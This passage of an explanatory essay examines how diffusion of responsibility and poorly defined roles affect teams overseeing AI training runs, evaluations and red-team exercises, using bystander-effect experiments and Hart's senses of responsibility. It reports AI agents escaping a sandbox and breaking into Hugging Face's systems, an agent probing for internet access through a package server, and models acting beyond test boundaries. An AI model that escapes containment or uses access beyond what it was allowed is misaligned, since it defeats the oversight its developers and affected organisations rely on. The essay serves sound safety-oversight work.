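# Role definition and diffusion of responsibility in teams overseeing AI training and evaluation

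## What changes when more people join a hazardous procedure

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person feels less duty to act because others who could act are present. Role definition means explicitly assigning a task to someone who accepts it, with the information and authority to do it and the conditions for acting. Both ideas come mostly from research on emergencies, hospitals, cockpits and control rooms. They now apply to companies that build large AI systems, because those companies are involving more people in the procedures for training and testing their models.

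In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, according to an OpenAI technical report. In the following months, AI laboratories let in outside evaluators. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months. More people can now notice a fault, but this may not make it more likely that somebody acts on it.

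### Training runs, evaluations and red-team exercises

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn one stretch of text into the next. During a training run, which lasts hours to months, a computing cluster adjusts those numbers. Early on, the model learns by predicting the next word across a vast amount of text. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* describes this stage. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the cluster strengthens whatever led to a good score. By then the model often works as an agent, running commands and using tools over many steps without anyone typing in between. The laboratory's researchers and engineers start the run and follow it, largely through graphs, logs and alerts.

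Some of the things that go wrong are mundane. OpenAI reported that in a May 2026 training run, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which the run blocked it from accessing. Nobody had meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through a server meant to supply software packages.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recounts that many earlier evaluations put a question to the model as a chatbot user would. Testing an agent takes more work, and when the test concerns a dangerous skill, engineers run it in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the company's other systems and from the internet. They may also switch safeguards off. OpenAI's ExploitGym, for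 instance, measures whether a model can find and exploit security holes. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block such activity in its public products, to find out the most the model could do. The test therefore removes a layer of protection while the model is carrying out attacks.

Laboratories mostly run these tests themselves. Anthropic, for example, advertised a job titled *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations*, in which one person would handle "end-to-end coordination" of the company's evaluations across research, product, marketing and engineering. Outside organizations also run some tests, such as METR's (2026) test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and a version labelled "railfree", along with the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.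 METR also found that the model's score depended heavily on what METR's staff detected and how they chose to treat it, so an evaluation can produce a poor measurement even when nothing breaks. Containment can also fail when outside organizations run the tests. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had found model activity beyond the intended boundaries of their tests.

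In a red-team exercise, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The testers may be employees, contractors or invited specialists, and they improvise more than they could in an evaluation with fixed tasks and scores. The obvious hazard is that an attack works on something real.

These procedures can produce activity that looks dangerous even when they are working as intended. An alarm in a chemical plant signals a problem, but in a hacking evaluation, a log full of attempted break-ins is expected. Anyone watching has to distinguish attacks within the test from attacks that have gone outside it. That requires knowing where the test's boundary lies, and not everyone in the room will know.

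### One engineer, then four people

Suppose an engineer at a laboratory starts an evaluation of a new model at nine in the evening. The model will attempt two hundred hacking tasks, each in its own sandbox, and the run should finish by morning. She is monitoring it alone, so if she doesn't respond to a problem, nobody will. At two o'clock the network log shows repeated requests from one sandbox for an address that is not on the permitted list. Somebody may have left a harmless address off the list, or the model may be trying to get out of the sandbox. She can keep reading the log, call the on-call security staff, or stop the run, which would waste a night of computing and might delay a launch.

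Now three people join her. A safety researcher wants to see how the new model behaves. A security engineer has come because an earlier run caused trouble on the network. An outside evaluator from a nonprofit will later publish an assessment. The same line appears at two o'clock, and all four see it. The engineer thinks the security engineer would speak up if it mattered. The security engineer doesn't know which addresses the tasks need, so he takes the line for part of the test. The safety researcher is reading the model's transcripts and leaves networks to the others. The outside evaluator is a guest and assumes the laboratory's staff know their own systems. No one speaks up, and the run continues until morning.

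The reverse is just as plausible. The engineer, alone and tired, scrolls past the line. With the others there, the security engineer asks what the address is, the researcher finds the passage in the transcript where the model planned the request, and they stop the run at ten past two. Nobody could tell from a list of who was present which version of the night took place.

Part of the trouble is that "adding a person" covers at least five different changes.

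- An observer is present without an assigned task in the procedure. The laboratories discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, to prevent leaks of trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Such an employee would have a job to do, but as far as the model's behaviour goes he would be an observer.
- A checker has the assignment of verifying someone else's work or watching for a stated kind of fault. The security engineer becomes one if somebody asks him to compare every outgoing request with the permitted list.
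- A second operator shares the controls. He can start, change or stop the run, and so can the engineer, which raises the question of what each expects the other to do.
- A superior can overrule the others. Her arrival may change who feels entitled to decide, even if she never touches anything.
- A representative of another organisation brings a different employer, a contract and limits on access. Apollo Research's staff at OpenAI, for example, must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation with an employee who has approached them without being on a pre-approved list, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

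One person can have several of these roles at once. A head of research who drops in at midnight to watch is both a superior and an observer. The engineer may take her silence as approval of the run, while she considers herself a visitor. In the example, nobody has told the safety researcher, the security engineer or the outside evaluator which of the five roles they have.

### Duty, cause and blame

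If the night ends badly, people will ask who was responsible, and they may well mean different things by the word. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished its senses in 1967 with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, meaning that he had a duty to them. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Things can also be responsible in this causal sense, as when the captain held the winter storms responsible. The courts then found him responsible for his negligence and for the lives and property lost, and he is morally responsible for the deaths, meaning that he is to blame. Hart's fourth sense is the mental capacity that makes a person answerable at all, which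 matters less here because nobody doubts that the staff have it.

The captain had the duty, caused the loss and deserved the blame. In a laboratory, duty, causation and blame can fall on different people. Say the sandbox had a way out because a contractor mistyped a network rule in March. The contractor caused the leak, but the duty to watch the log at two in the morning lies with whoever took it on, if anybody did. Blame depends on further facts, mainly what each person could control and what each knew or should have known. The security engineer, who had never seen the list of permitted addresses, has a better excuse than the engineer who wrote it.

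Most of what follows concerns duty, which Hart called role-responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams that combine people and AI, gives a plain version of the question: whose duty was it, or is it, to do something about this? Hart used "role" broadly. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, that agreement makes each of them responsible for their part. By that standard, the four people in the example could create roles with a minute's conversation at nine o'clock. Hart was less sure about very small duties. A soldier whose officer orders him to pick up a piece of litter has a duty, though few would call it "a responsibility". Hart guessed that the word fits duties that need care and attention over a stretch of time, which would include watching a log through the night but probably not clicking "approve"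 once.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) divides role-responsibility further, into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and holds that an AI system can have only tasks. A program can therefore have the task of scanning the network log, but if it misses the line, only a human can have breached a duty.

Roles can also fail because they were badly assigned, even if nobody neglects one. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) models responsibility in safety-critical AI systems with the formula "Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)", where the occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission. The paper builds on earlier work that listed ways an assignment can go wrong: it may be missing, duplicated or never communicated. Any of these could have happened on the night in the example. Perhaps nobody was assigned to check the network log, or the engineer and the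 security engineer both were and each left it to the other, or the head of the team assigned it to the safety researcher in a message that she hasn't opened.

Boxer argues that every normal adult has a standing responsibility for her own conduct simply as a moral agent, without any office or agreement. If that is right, having no assigned task does not excuse the outside evaluator who keeps quiet about the strange address. Diffusion of responsibility is supposed to weaken the engineer's sense of her duty to watch her own run when three people sit down beside her, but the duty itself stays the same.

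Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that Hart's scheme leans too far towards blame. In his view, a more basic sense of responsibility is the ability to explain oneself by giving a justification or an excuse, whether or not it is a good one. This correction is useful to anyone who wants to learn from an incident. The morning after, a manager can ask the lone engineer why she let the run continue, and she will talk about the log, the address and the downside of stopping. If four people were there, each can answer by pointing to one of the others.

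### The argument and its rival

The case for worrying about larger teams has four premises:

1. Each added person lowers everyone's felt duty to act.
2. A lower felt duty lowers effort and reporting.
3. The extra pairs of eyes do not make up the loss.
4. Defined roles restore what the team has lost.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, sending three more people into the room without instructions makes the evaluation more dangerous than it was with one engineer. If premise 4 also holds, the laboratory can easily fix this without removing them.

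The premises need different kinds of evidence. An experiment can test whether people feel less responsible when others are present. The claim about effort and reporting covers two kinds of behaviour that could easily occur separately. The engineer may read the log less closely because others are reading it, or she may read it just as closely and not report what she sees. The claim about defined roles depends on what "defined" means. It could mean only that someone's name is on a rota, or that the person knows which addresses are permitted and has the authority to stop the run.

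Premise 3 is a claim about quantities, and some invented numbers show how large an effect it requires. Suppose the engineer alone has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the line and acting on it. If each of four people had that chance, and their misses were independent, at least one of them would act about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). For the four to do worse than the engineer alone, each person's chance would have to fall steeply, to about 20 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴ is roughly 59 per cent). But assuming independence probably overstates how much the extra people help. If all four miss the line for the same reason, such as not having the list of permitted addresses to hand, the extra people add very little, and a slight fall in effort is enough to leave the group worse off.

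Premise 3 also has a weaker reading, on which additional people help, but by less than their number suggests. This would still be a reason to define roles, but not to make the team smaller.

On the rival view, more observers catch more errors, and the laboratory should let them in without waiting to define every duty perfectly. One reason is the 97 per cent figure. Another is that the newcomers know things the engineer may not. A security engineer knows what an odd request looks like, and a safety researcher knows how models behave when a task is impossible. Newcomers may also notice failures that the laboratory did not anticipate and so could not assign anyone to watch for. OpenAI has defended outside assessment in similar terms. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such assessment helps to "protect against blind spots", and ITPro's *OpenAI pens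 AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company said a year later that external testing lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

An outside evaluator may also find it easier to speak up because, unlike the engineer who stops the run, they don't have to explain a delayed launch to a manager at the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and says they should hold no equity in the company they assess. The engineer may also read the log more carefully when she knows that the person sitting next to her will publish a report, in which case premise 1 is wrong about the direction of the effect.

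Someone who holds the rival view can accept that people feel less responsible when others are involved, and even that they then try less hard, but deny that this loss outweighs the gain. The disagreement about roles is different, because a narrowly defined role might keep out useful knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, wants outside researchers to be free to interview a laboratory's employees because "They tell you what you're missing", as she told reporters quoted by Boise State Public Radio. Such knowledge comes up in conversation, often from someone whom no organization chart would have assigned the question. A security engineer who is told to watch the network log and leave the transcripts to others will probably watch the log very well, but may miss the model's plan for leaving the sandbox if it is in the transcripts.

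## Diffusion of responsibility and what the experiments show

Any of four things could explain why none of the four people watching the evaluation that night mentioned the odd request. Psychologists have a name for each, though people often use "diffusion of responsibility" loosely for all of them.

- Diffusion of responsibility is at work if the security engineer thinks the request looks wrong but, with three other people able to deal with it, doesn't feel that it is up to him.
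- Pluralistic ignorance is the error of reading other people's inaction as evidence that nothing is wrong. The engineer is uneasy about the address, looks up, sees three calm faces and decides that it must belong to the test. The others are just as uneasy, and one of the calm faces they see is hers.
- Fear of embarrassment, or audience inhibition, is reluctance to act in front of people who may think badly of you for it. The safety researcher is fairly sure that something is wrong, but she doesn't want to ask what may be a stupid question about networks with a security engineer and a guest listening.
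- Social loafing is the fall in individual effort when work is pooled and individual contributions are hard to identify. The outside evaluator skims the log because three others are reading it, and never takes the line in.

These causes can all operate on the same night, but they need different conditions. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a teaching text, places pluralistic ignorance at the stage when people are still working out whether there is a problem, and diffusion of responsibility at the later stage when they decide whose problem it is. The security engineer can leave a problem to colleagues in another building as long as he knows they are there. But he has to see their calm to be misled by it, and he has to think they can see him to feel embarrassed. Loafing sets in before anyone has something to report. Putting the four people in separate rooms would therefore remove some of these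 causes and leave others. The best-known experiment on the subject used roughly this arrangement.

### The seizure experiment

The research began with a newspaper story about the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments for more than half an hour without calling the police. The story was wrong, according to a psychology textbook on the site of CNM, an American college. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) points out that at least one neighbour apparently shouted at the attacker to leave her alone. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané accepted the story as reported, but their experiment doesn't depend on whether it was true.

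Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 students at New York University, most of them women. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, believing they were taking part in a discussion of personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had said that he wouldn't be listening. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began calmly, then grew louder and less coherent, asked for help, said that he was going to die, choked and went silent. The student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing.

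The experimenters mainly varied how many other people each student thought could hear. Some believed they were alone with the victim, some that one other person was listening, and some that four others were. An assistant sat at the end of the corridor, and the experimenters timed how long each student took to leave her room, stopping after six minutes.

| Listeners, counting the student | Students tested | Reported before the recording ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one reports, if all act independently |
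|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The middle columns show what people usually mean by the bystander effect. A student who thought that four others were listening was much less likely to report the seizure in time, and much slower to report it. The last column shows whether anybody comes, which is what matters to the victim.

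### Adding up the listeners

The last column uses the same formula as the 97 per cent for the engineer's team of four, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of listeners and *p* is the probability that each reports. With five listeners at 31 per cent, the probability that none reports is 0.69⁵, or about 16 per cent, so the probability that at least one does is about 84 per cent. This is almost the same as the 85 per cent for a single listener. To match that figure exactly, each of the five would need to report with a probability of about 32 per cent, which is close to the 31 per cent for Darley and Latané's students.

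That is too uncertain to treat as a law, because the 31 per cent who got up were four of 13 students. The estimate for a group of five would be 91 per cent if one more student had got up, and 73 per cent if one fewer had.

Darley and Latané did the same calculation for different moments during the seizure. Forty-five seconds in, a lone listener had about an even chance of having gone for help, while nobody in the five-listener condition had done so. After the first minute or so, the chance of help was high whatever the number of listeners. By the end of the six minutes, every lone student had reported the seizure, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had an independent 62 per cent chance of reporting, at least one would report more than 99 per cent of the time. These figures suggest that a group is slow to act but that someone usually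 does. Whether that is good enough in a laboratory depends on what the model can do in the meantime. A few minutes' delay is acceptable if the firewall has blocked a stray request, but may be too long if an agent is already using a stolen password.

The calculation assumes that the listeners act independently. This is fairly reasonable for the seizure study, because the students were strangers in separate rooms and could not influence each other. Strictly speaking, there was no group, because each session had only one real student and the other voices were recordings. But independence is a poor assumption for four people who sit around the same screens and can see each other. At the extreme, if five people always act or fail to act together, the chance that at least one reports is the same as the chance for any one of them, which here is 31 per cent. A real team will fall somewhere between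 31 and 84 per cent, but we can't work out where from the formula.

The experiment measured behaviour, from which Darley and Latané inferred that responsibility had become diffuse. When asked afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. Either they were wrong about themselves, which is quite possible, or something other than felt duty slowed them down. The argument for worrying about large teams starts from the premise that each added person lowers everyone's felt duty, and this premise has less direct support than the size of the effect suggests. If staff say after an incident that they weren't leaving it to each other, a manager shouldn't put much weight on that answer.

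The students who never reported the seizure weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided, afraid both of leaving someone to suffer and of making fools of themselves or spoiling the experiment. On a list of thoughts they might have had, 26 of 65 students ticked that they didn't know exactly what was happening, and 20 that it must be some sort of fake. Someone watching a hacking evaluation has far better reason to think either, since most of the attacks in the log are supposed to be there.

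### When people can see each other

Latané and Darley also ran an experiment in which the bystanders shared a room. According to a textbook chapter from Lumen Learning, people filled in a questionnaire, either alone or in groups of three, while the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent. Within four minutes, 75 per cent of those working alone had reported the smoke, compared with 12 per cent of the groups. In five of the eight groups nobody ever reported it, even when smoke filled the room.

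If three people had each acted independently and as they would alone, at least one would have made a report about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the eight real groups, or 38 per cent, produced a report. That is about half the rate for one person alone, so in this experiment the extra people made a report less likely. Eight groups is a small sample, but the 38 per cent was observed in real groups and doesn't depend on assuming independence.

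Diffusion of responsibility may partly explain why groups in the smoke study were less likely to report the smoke than people alone. The seizure study tested diffusion by itself, though, and there someone in a group was about as likely to help as a lone bystander. The further drop in the smoke study probably comes from what the people in the room could see. Smoke from a vent might be a fire or steam, and anyone who glanced at the other two saw them filling in a questionnaire, which could suggest that nothing was wrong.

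Stalder found a similar pattern when he reanalysed the studies that Latané and a colleague, Steve Nida, had reviewed in 1981. He sorted them by whether the bystanders could see or talk to each other. Where they were separated, the victim got help in 82 per cent of cases from a lone bystander and in 89 per cent from a group, and the chance of help tended to rise with group size. The 1981 review had missed this difference because of a small arithmetical error. Where real groups shared a room, someone helped in 61 per cent of cases with one bystander, 51 per cent with two, 49 per cent with three and 58 per cent with five. Stalder found no correlation there between group size and help, although in the original paired comparisons victims were significantly less likely to get help from a group than from a single bystander.

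There is some reason to doubt the 89 per cent figure. In most of the studies of separated bystanders, the others were imaginary, as in the seizure experiment, so the group's figure was calculated with the same formula and the same assumption of independence. Stalder found two studies of requests for help by e-mail or online that used real groups. In those studies too, asking more people raised the chance that somebody answered but lowered each person's chance of answering. He also warns that the two sets of studies may differ in more than whether people could communicate.

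I don't think this justifies having a laboratory's four people watch the run from four different rooms, though taken at face value it would favour that. People in separate rooms lose the chance to ask each other what the address is, and in the better version of the night that question saved them. A shared chat channel is an awkward middle case, because people can't see each other's faces but can see that nobody has posted.

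### Danger, and fights in the street

The fall in individual helping has held up across many studies. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, reports that Latané and Nida's 1981 review found it in 48 of 56 comparisons, with about 75 per cent of people helping when alone and under 53 per cent when others were present. *The Bystander-Effect*, by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), pooled 105 results from the 1960s to 2010, covering more than 7,700 participants. It found that the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (−0.35), which is considerably smaller than the difference between 85 and 31 per cent.

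The effect varies widely between situations. Fischer and colleagues found that it was weaker when people perceived the emergency as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when stepping in carried a physical risk such as injury. They argue that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and that the resulting alarm pushes them to act.

An earlier experiment led by Fischer shows how much danger can change the result. According to the British Psychological Society, participants became aware of a man turning violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those sitting alone went to help, but only 6 per cent of those sitting with a supposed fellow participant did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. If two bystanders each helped independently at the lower rates, the chance that at least one would help would be 12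 per cent against the small man, far below the 50 per cent for one person alone, and 64 per cent against the large man, well above the 44 per cent for one person alone.

This finding, sometimes offered as evidence that people act when it really matters, reassures me less about AI laboratories. Fischer and colleagues explain that danger helps because it makes the emergency obvious. A request to an unlisted address may be the start of something very serious, but it appears on the screen as one line among thousands. Stopping the run means a lost night and an awkward conversation, but no physical danger. The unclear warning and the lack of physical danger both resemble the conditions in which the bystander effect is stronger.

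Field evidence from real emergencies seems much more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Camera operators were instructed to record every conflict, from animated arguments to serious assaults. Of 1,225 clips, the researchers kept the 219 that showed a conflict clearly from an early point and before any police arrived. They then counted everyone who tried to calm things down by gesturing, touching, blocking, pulling people apart or looking after a victim. At least one bystander did so in 90.9 per cent of the clips, and the average number of interveners was 3.76.

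More bystanders also meant a better chance that somebody would step in. Each additional person multiplied the odds of intervention by 1.10. At odds of ten to one, roughly the level here, one more person raises the odds to eleven to one and the chance of intervention from 90.9 to about 91.7 per cent, a small gain that builds up in a crowd.

Philpot and colleagues caution that their findings don't refute the bystander effect. They didn't compare people in crowds with people alone. An average of about 16 bystanders was present, so most of the people in a typical clip did nothing, as one would expect if each felt less bound to act. Their data do count against the strong form of the third premise, that additional bystanders don't make up for each person's lower likelihood of helping. In street fights they seem to, although the study is correlational and busy streets may differ from quiet ones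 in other ways.

The footage also shows that the estimated rate of intervention depends on which events get recorded. Earlier studies put the rate anywhere from about 11 to 74 per cent, and several relied on police files. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) points out that these files leave out fights that bystanders broke up before anyone called the police. An AI laboratory's incident reports could have the same gap. If the team stops the run at ten past two because the security engineer asked a question, there may be no incident to write up, and the reports will make teams look more passive than they are.

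Intervening in a street fight is still very different from responding to a network log. Bystanders can see that a fight is happening, whereas someone reading the log needs a list of permitted addresses to recognise a problem. A second person also makes it physically safer to pull someone away, which Fischer and colleagues count as a separate reason why company sometimes helps. Physical safety isn't really a factor when the job is to call the on-call staff.

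### Effort that nobody can trace

The bystanders described so far all faced an emergency, but people overseeing an evaluation mostly read through hours of uneventful logs. The presence of other people may first affect how well they read those logs.

In early research on group effort, Max Ringelmann, a French professor of agricultural engineering, asked men to pull on a rope. One man pulled 63 kilograms on average, but eight men together pulled 248, less than four times as much. The men may have tried less hard in a group, or they may not have all pulled at the same instant. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated these explanations by asking male students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of other people shouting. A student could believe he was shouting with others when he was alone,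 so any drop in volume had to come from him trying less hard, not from bad timing.

Students who thought that one other person was shouting with them reached 82 per cent of their solo intensity, and those who thought five others were shouting reached 74 per cent. In real groups of six, output per person fell to 36 per cent. Latané and colleagues attribute about half of that loss to reduced effort and half to poor coordination. The group of six still made a bit more than twice as much noise as one person shouting alone.

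A drop to 74 per cent is small compared with what the argument against large teams requires. If the lone engineer's 60 per cent chance of noticing the line and acting on it fell in proportion, each of the four people in the room would have about a 44 per cent chance. At least one of them would still act about 90 per cent of the time if their misses were independent, compared with 97 per cent if nobody loafed. The proportionality is a guess, and we can learn little from five seconds of shouting about how people watch a screen until morning. But loafing of this size would make the team unreliable only if people slacked off at the same times, for example by all skipping the dull stretch around two o'clock, which seems plausible enough to worry about.

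A 1977 study of mental work, cited by Latané and colleagues, provides slightly closer evidence. People judged poems and editorials, either as the only person responsible or as one of a group of evaluators who couldn't be individually identified. Those in the group reported putting in less mental effort, but their self-reports don't establish how much worse their judgments were.

One explanation Latané and colleagues offer for social loafing is that nobody can trace the group's output back to individual members, so each can expect neither proper credit for working hard nor blame for slacking. If six people share a reward equally, each gets back only a sixth of what their own effort adds. They suggest that making each person's contribution identifiable should remove the temptation to loaf. In 1993, Karau and Williams proposed a broader account, the collective effort model. As FORRT's *Social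 Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* summarises it, people reduce their effort when they expect that nobody will recognise or reward their contribution. The FORRT page adds that feeling redundant can have the same effect. Four people reading the same log, with no record of who read what, have reason to feel both unrecognised and redundant.

The same research suggests a defense of outside evaluators. Latané and colleagues kept the number of people watching constant while they varied the number supposedly shouting, because some theories hold that an audience makes people try harder at a simple, familiar task. An evaluator who shares the reading of the log with the engineer gives her a reason to ease off, but one who watches how she reads it and will publish a report may give her a reason to concentrate. An attendance list would not show which of these roles the evaluator had.

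### From strangers to colleagues

Much of the laboratory evidence for the bystander effect comes from students who had never met and who faced a one-off event they had no training for. A security engineer has seen odd requests before, knows whom to call, and will see the same colleagues tomorrow, so it is unclear how much of the effect should carry over to that setting.

The bystander effect is probably somewhat weaker in teams. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the bystanders weren't strangers, and also when the other bystanders were ordinary participants free to react rather than actors told to sit still. Among the studies that Stalder re-examined, the one most favourable to groups also comes about as close as any of them to testing a profession with a duty to step in. It dates from 1971 and used members of social-service organisations, who had presumably joined partly because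 they wanted to help. The estimated chance of help from a group was 43 percentage points higher than from one person alone.

People who know each other aren't always more likely to act, though. *The Responsive Bystander* (2008) reports four experiments in which a larger group could encourage intervention as well as inhibit it, depending on how the people involved were grouped socially. A close team probably follows its own norms more faithfully than strangers would. If everyone at the laboratory believes that you stop a run whenever you're in doubt, having colleagues present should make stopping easier. But it may make stopping harder if they believe that good engineers don't kill a run the week before a launch, because there are more people to disappoint.

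Pluralistic ignorance seems to me the most likely of the four to persist among professionals, and it might even get worse. A stranger's calm face in a smoky room is weak evidence that there's no fire, but a security engineer's is decent evidence that a network request is harmless, provided that he has looked at it and knows which addresses the tasks need. In the example he doesn't have the list of addresses, and the others can't tell that from his expression.

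One variation of the seizure experiment comes close to this. Darley and Latané told some students that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five of these students reported the seizure, though five is too small a sample to support a firm conclusion. (Experiments that explicitly gave one bystander the duty are a separate matter.) Darley and Latané's explanation was that reporting took no medical skill, since anybody can walk down a corridor and find the experimenter. Calling the on-call staff is just as easy, but it is harder to decide that the line in the log is worth a call, so the engineer has a better excuse than those students had for leaving it to the expert beside her.

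## What a defined role contains and whether assigning one changes behaviour

Nobody in the example had asked the security engineer to check the network log, so he could reasonably treat the odd request as somebody else's problem. Suppose the engineer instead takes two minutes at nine o'clock to give him the job. She asks him to compare every outgoing request with the list of permitted addresses, which she puts on his screen. If a sandbox requests an unlisted address more than once, he pauses it without asking anyone and then tells her. He agrees. If he has to leave the room, he tells the safety researcher what he has seen so far and she takes over.

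That conversation has seven parts, and the role can fail if any of them is missing.

| Part of the role | In the example | What happens at two o'clock without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | The security engineer | The engineer asked "security" to watch the log. He thinks she meant the on-call staff, and they think she meant him. |
| A task | Comparing outgoing requests with the list | He agreed to "keep an eye on security", so he watches for intruders coming in and ignores requests going out. |
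| Information | The list of permitted addresses | He sees the request but can't tell whether it belongs to the test. |
| A condition for acting | A second request for an unlisted address | He knows the address isn't on the list, and waits to see whether things get worse. |
| Authority | Permission to pause a sandbox | He wants to pause it and spends forty minutes trying to reach a manager who is asleep. |
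| Acceptance | He says he'll do it | The engineer asked him while he was on the phone and took a nod for a yes. |
| A hand-over | The safety researcher takes over when he leaves | He went to find something to eat at a quarter to two, and she didn't know the log was now hers. |

An incomplete role can be worse than none. If nobody has the job, the engineer may occasionally check the log herself. Once she believes the security engineer is responsible for it, she may stop checking, and she will take his silence to mean that the requests are fine. If he doesn't have the list, his silence isn't evidence of that, but she has no way of knowing.

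Agreeing to watch the log may make the matter feel more like the security engineer's own business. Chekroun and Brauer (2002), in *The bystander effect and social control behavior*, studied when people show disapproval to someone breaking a social norm. They predicted that the presence of others would hold people back only when those people had little personal stake. If that is right, the security engineer's agreement should partly protect against the effect of having three colleagues in the room.

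### What a RACI chart leaves out

Many organisations record roles in a RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side, people along the top and a letter in each cell. R (responsible) marks the person who does the work. A (accountable) marks the person who answers for the result, and by convention each task has exactly one. C (consulted) marks people to consult before a decision, and I (informed) marks people to inform about it. For checking the network log, the security engineer might be responsible, the engineer accountable, the safety researcher consulted and the outside evaluator informed.

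Filling in the grid takes little effort and can reveal that nobody has a task, or that two people each think the other has it. But the grid shows only who has which task, and only for the tasks its author thought of. The R in the security engineer's column doesn't give him a list of addresses, a condition for acting or a time when the job passes to someone else, and he may never have seen the chart. The A in the engineer's column doesn't specify whether she may stop the run. The C could do harm if the security engineer thinks it means he must find the safety researcher before he pauses anything.

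Work psychologists call the uncertainty these gaps create role ambiguity. A 2000 meta-analysis by Tubre and Collins found that people who were less sure what their job required tended to perform it somewhat worse. This is only a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way, since a manager may explain more to someone who is already doing well. The finding also concerns ordinary jobs over months or years, not one night's watch. *Operationalizing interprofessional collaborative practice*, a review of the concept of teamwork in healthcare, links role ambiguity to duplicated work and missed tasks. It also notes that the American Heart Association counts clear role assignment among eight elements of an effective resuscitation team. That advice is sensible, but experiments on assigning roles have had mixed results.

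### Asking a stranger to watch a radio

The most encouraging evidence that assigning a role changes behaviour comes from experiments with staged thefts. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, Moriarty (1975) had a supposed thief take a portable radio from an unattended blanket at Jones Beach, New York, and a suitcase in New York City Automat cafeterias while its owner was away. In both settings, people who had agreed beforehand to watch the belongings were more likely to stop the thief than people who hadn't. At the beach, they were also more likely to notice the theft.

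The result about noticing is especially relevant to an evaluation. Every student in the seizure experiment heard the seizure, so the experiment could only test what people do once they know something has happened. Moriarty's beachgoers could easily have missed the theft, as anyone can miss a line in a log, and agreeing to watch seems to have made them look.

Moriarty argues that bystanders often feel torn about intervening, and that a prior commitment simplifies the decision. For example, a security engineer who has already agreed to pause a sandbox after a second unlisted request has much less to decide when that request occurs.

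Austin (1979), in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, found an even stronger effect in a pretest, where a prior verbal commitment was "absolutely necessary for intervention". His later experiments therefore began with an experimenter asking a student to watch some belongings. Once students had made this commitment, the rate of intervention was high when the victim stood to lose a lot, but men and women still behaved very differently when the loss was small. A security engineer who thinks unlisted requests are trivial may therefore be slow to act on them even if he has promised to.

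Austin's procedure complicates the idea that roles work by undoing diffusion of responsibility, because the students were sitting alone in a corridor, usually reading. They had nobody to leave the problem to, yet without a commitment they didn't step in. Being asked to watch the belongings seems to have given them a duty they would not otherwise have felt. The fourth premise of the argument about large teams was that defined roles restore what the team has lost. On this evidence, roles may add something that a person alone also lacks, in which case the lone engineer would benefit from a stated condition for stopping the run as much as a team would.

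Asking a colleague to watch a log is unlikely to work as well, because the request leaves more of the role undefined. "Would you watch my things?" establishes almost all of the role, since the person asked can see the radio, knows roughly what theft looks like, has the owner's permission to object and is off duty when the owner comes back. With "Would you watch the log?", the engineer has to separately supply a list of what to check, the condition for acting and the authority to pause anything.

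### Leaders who were only leaders on paper

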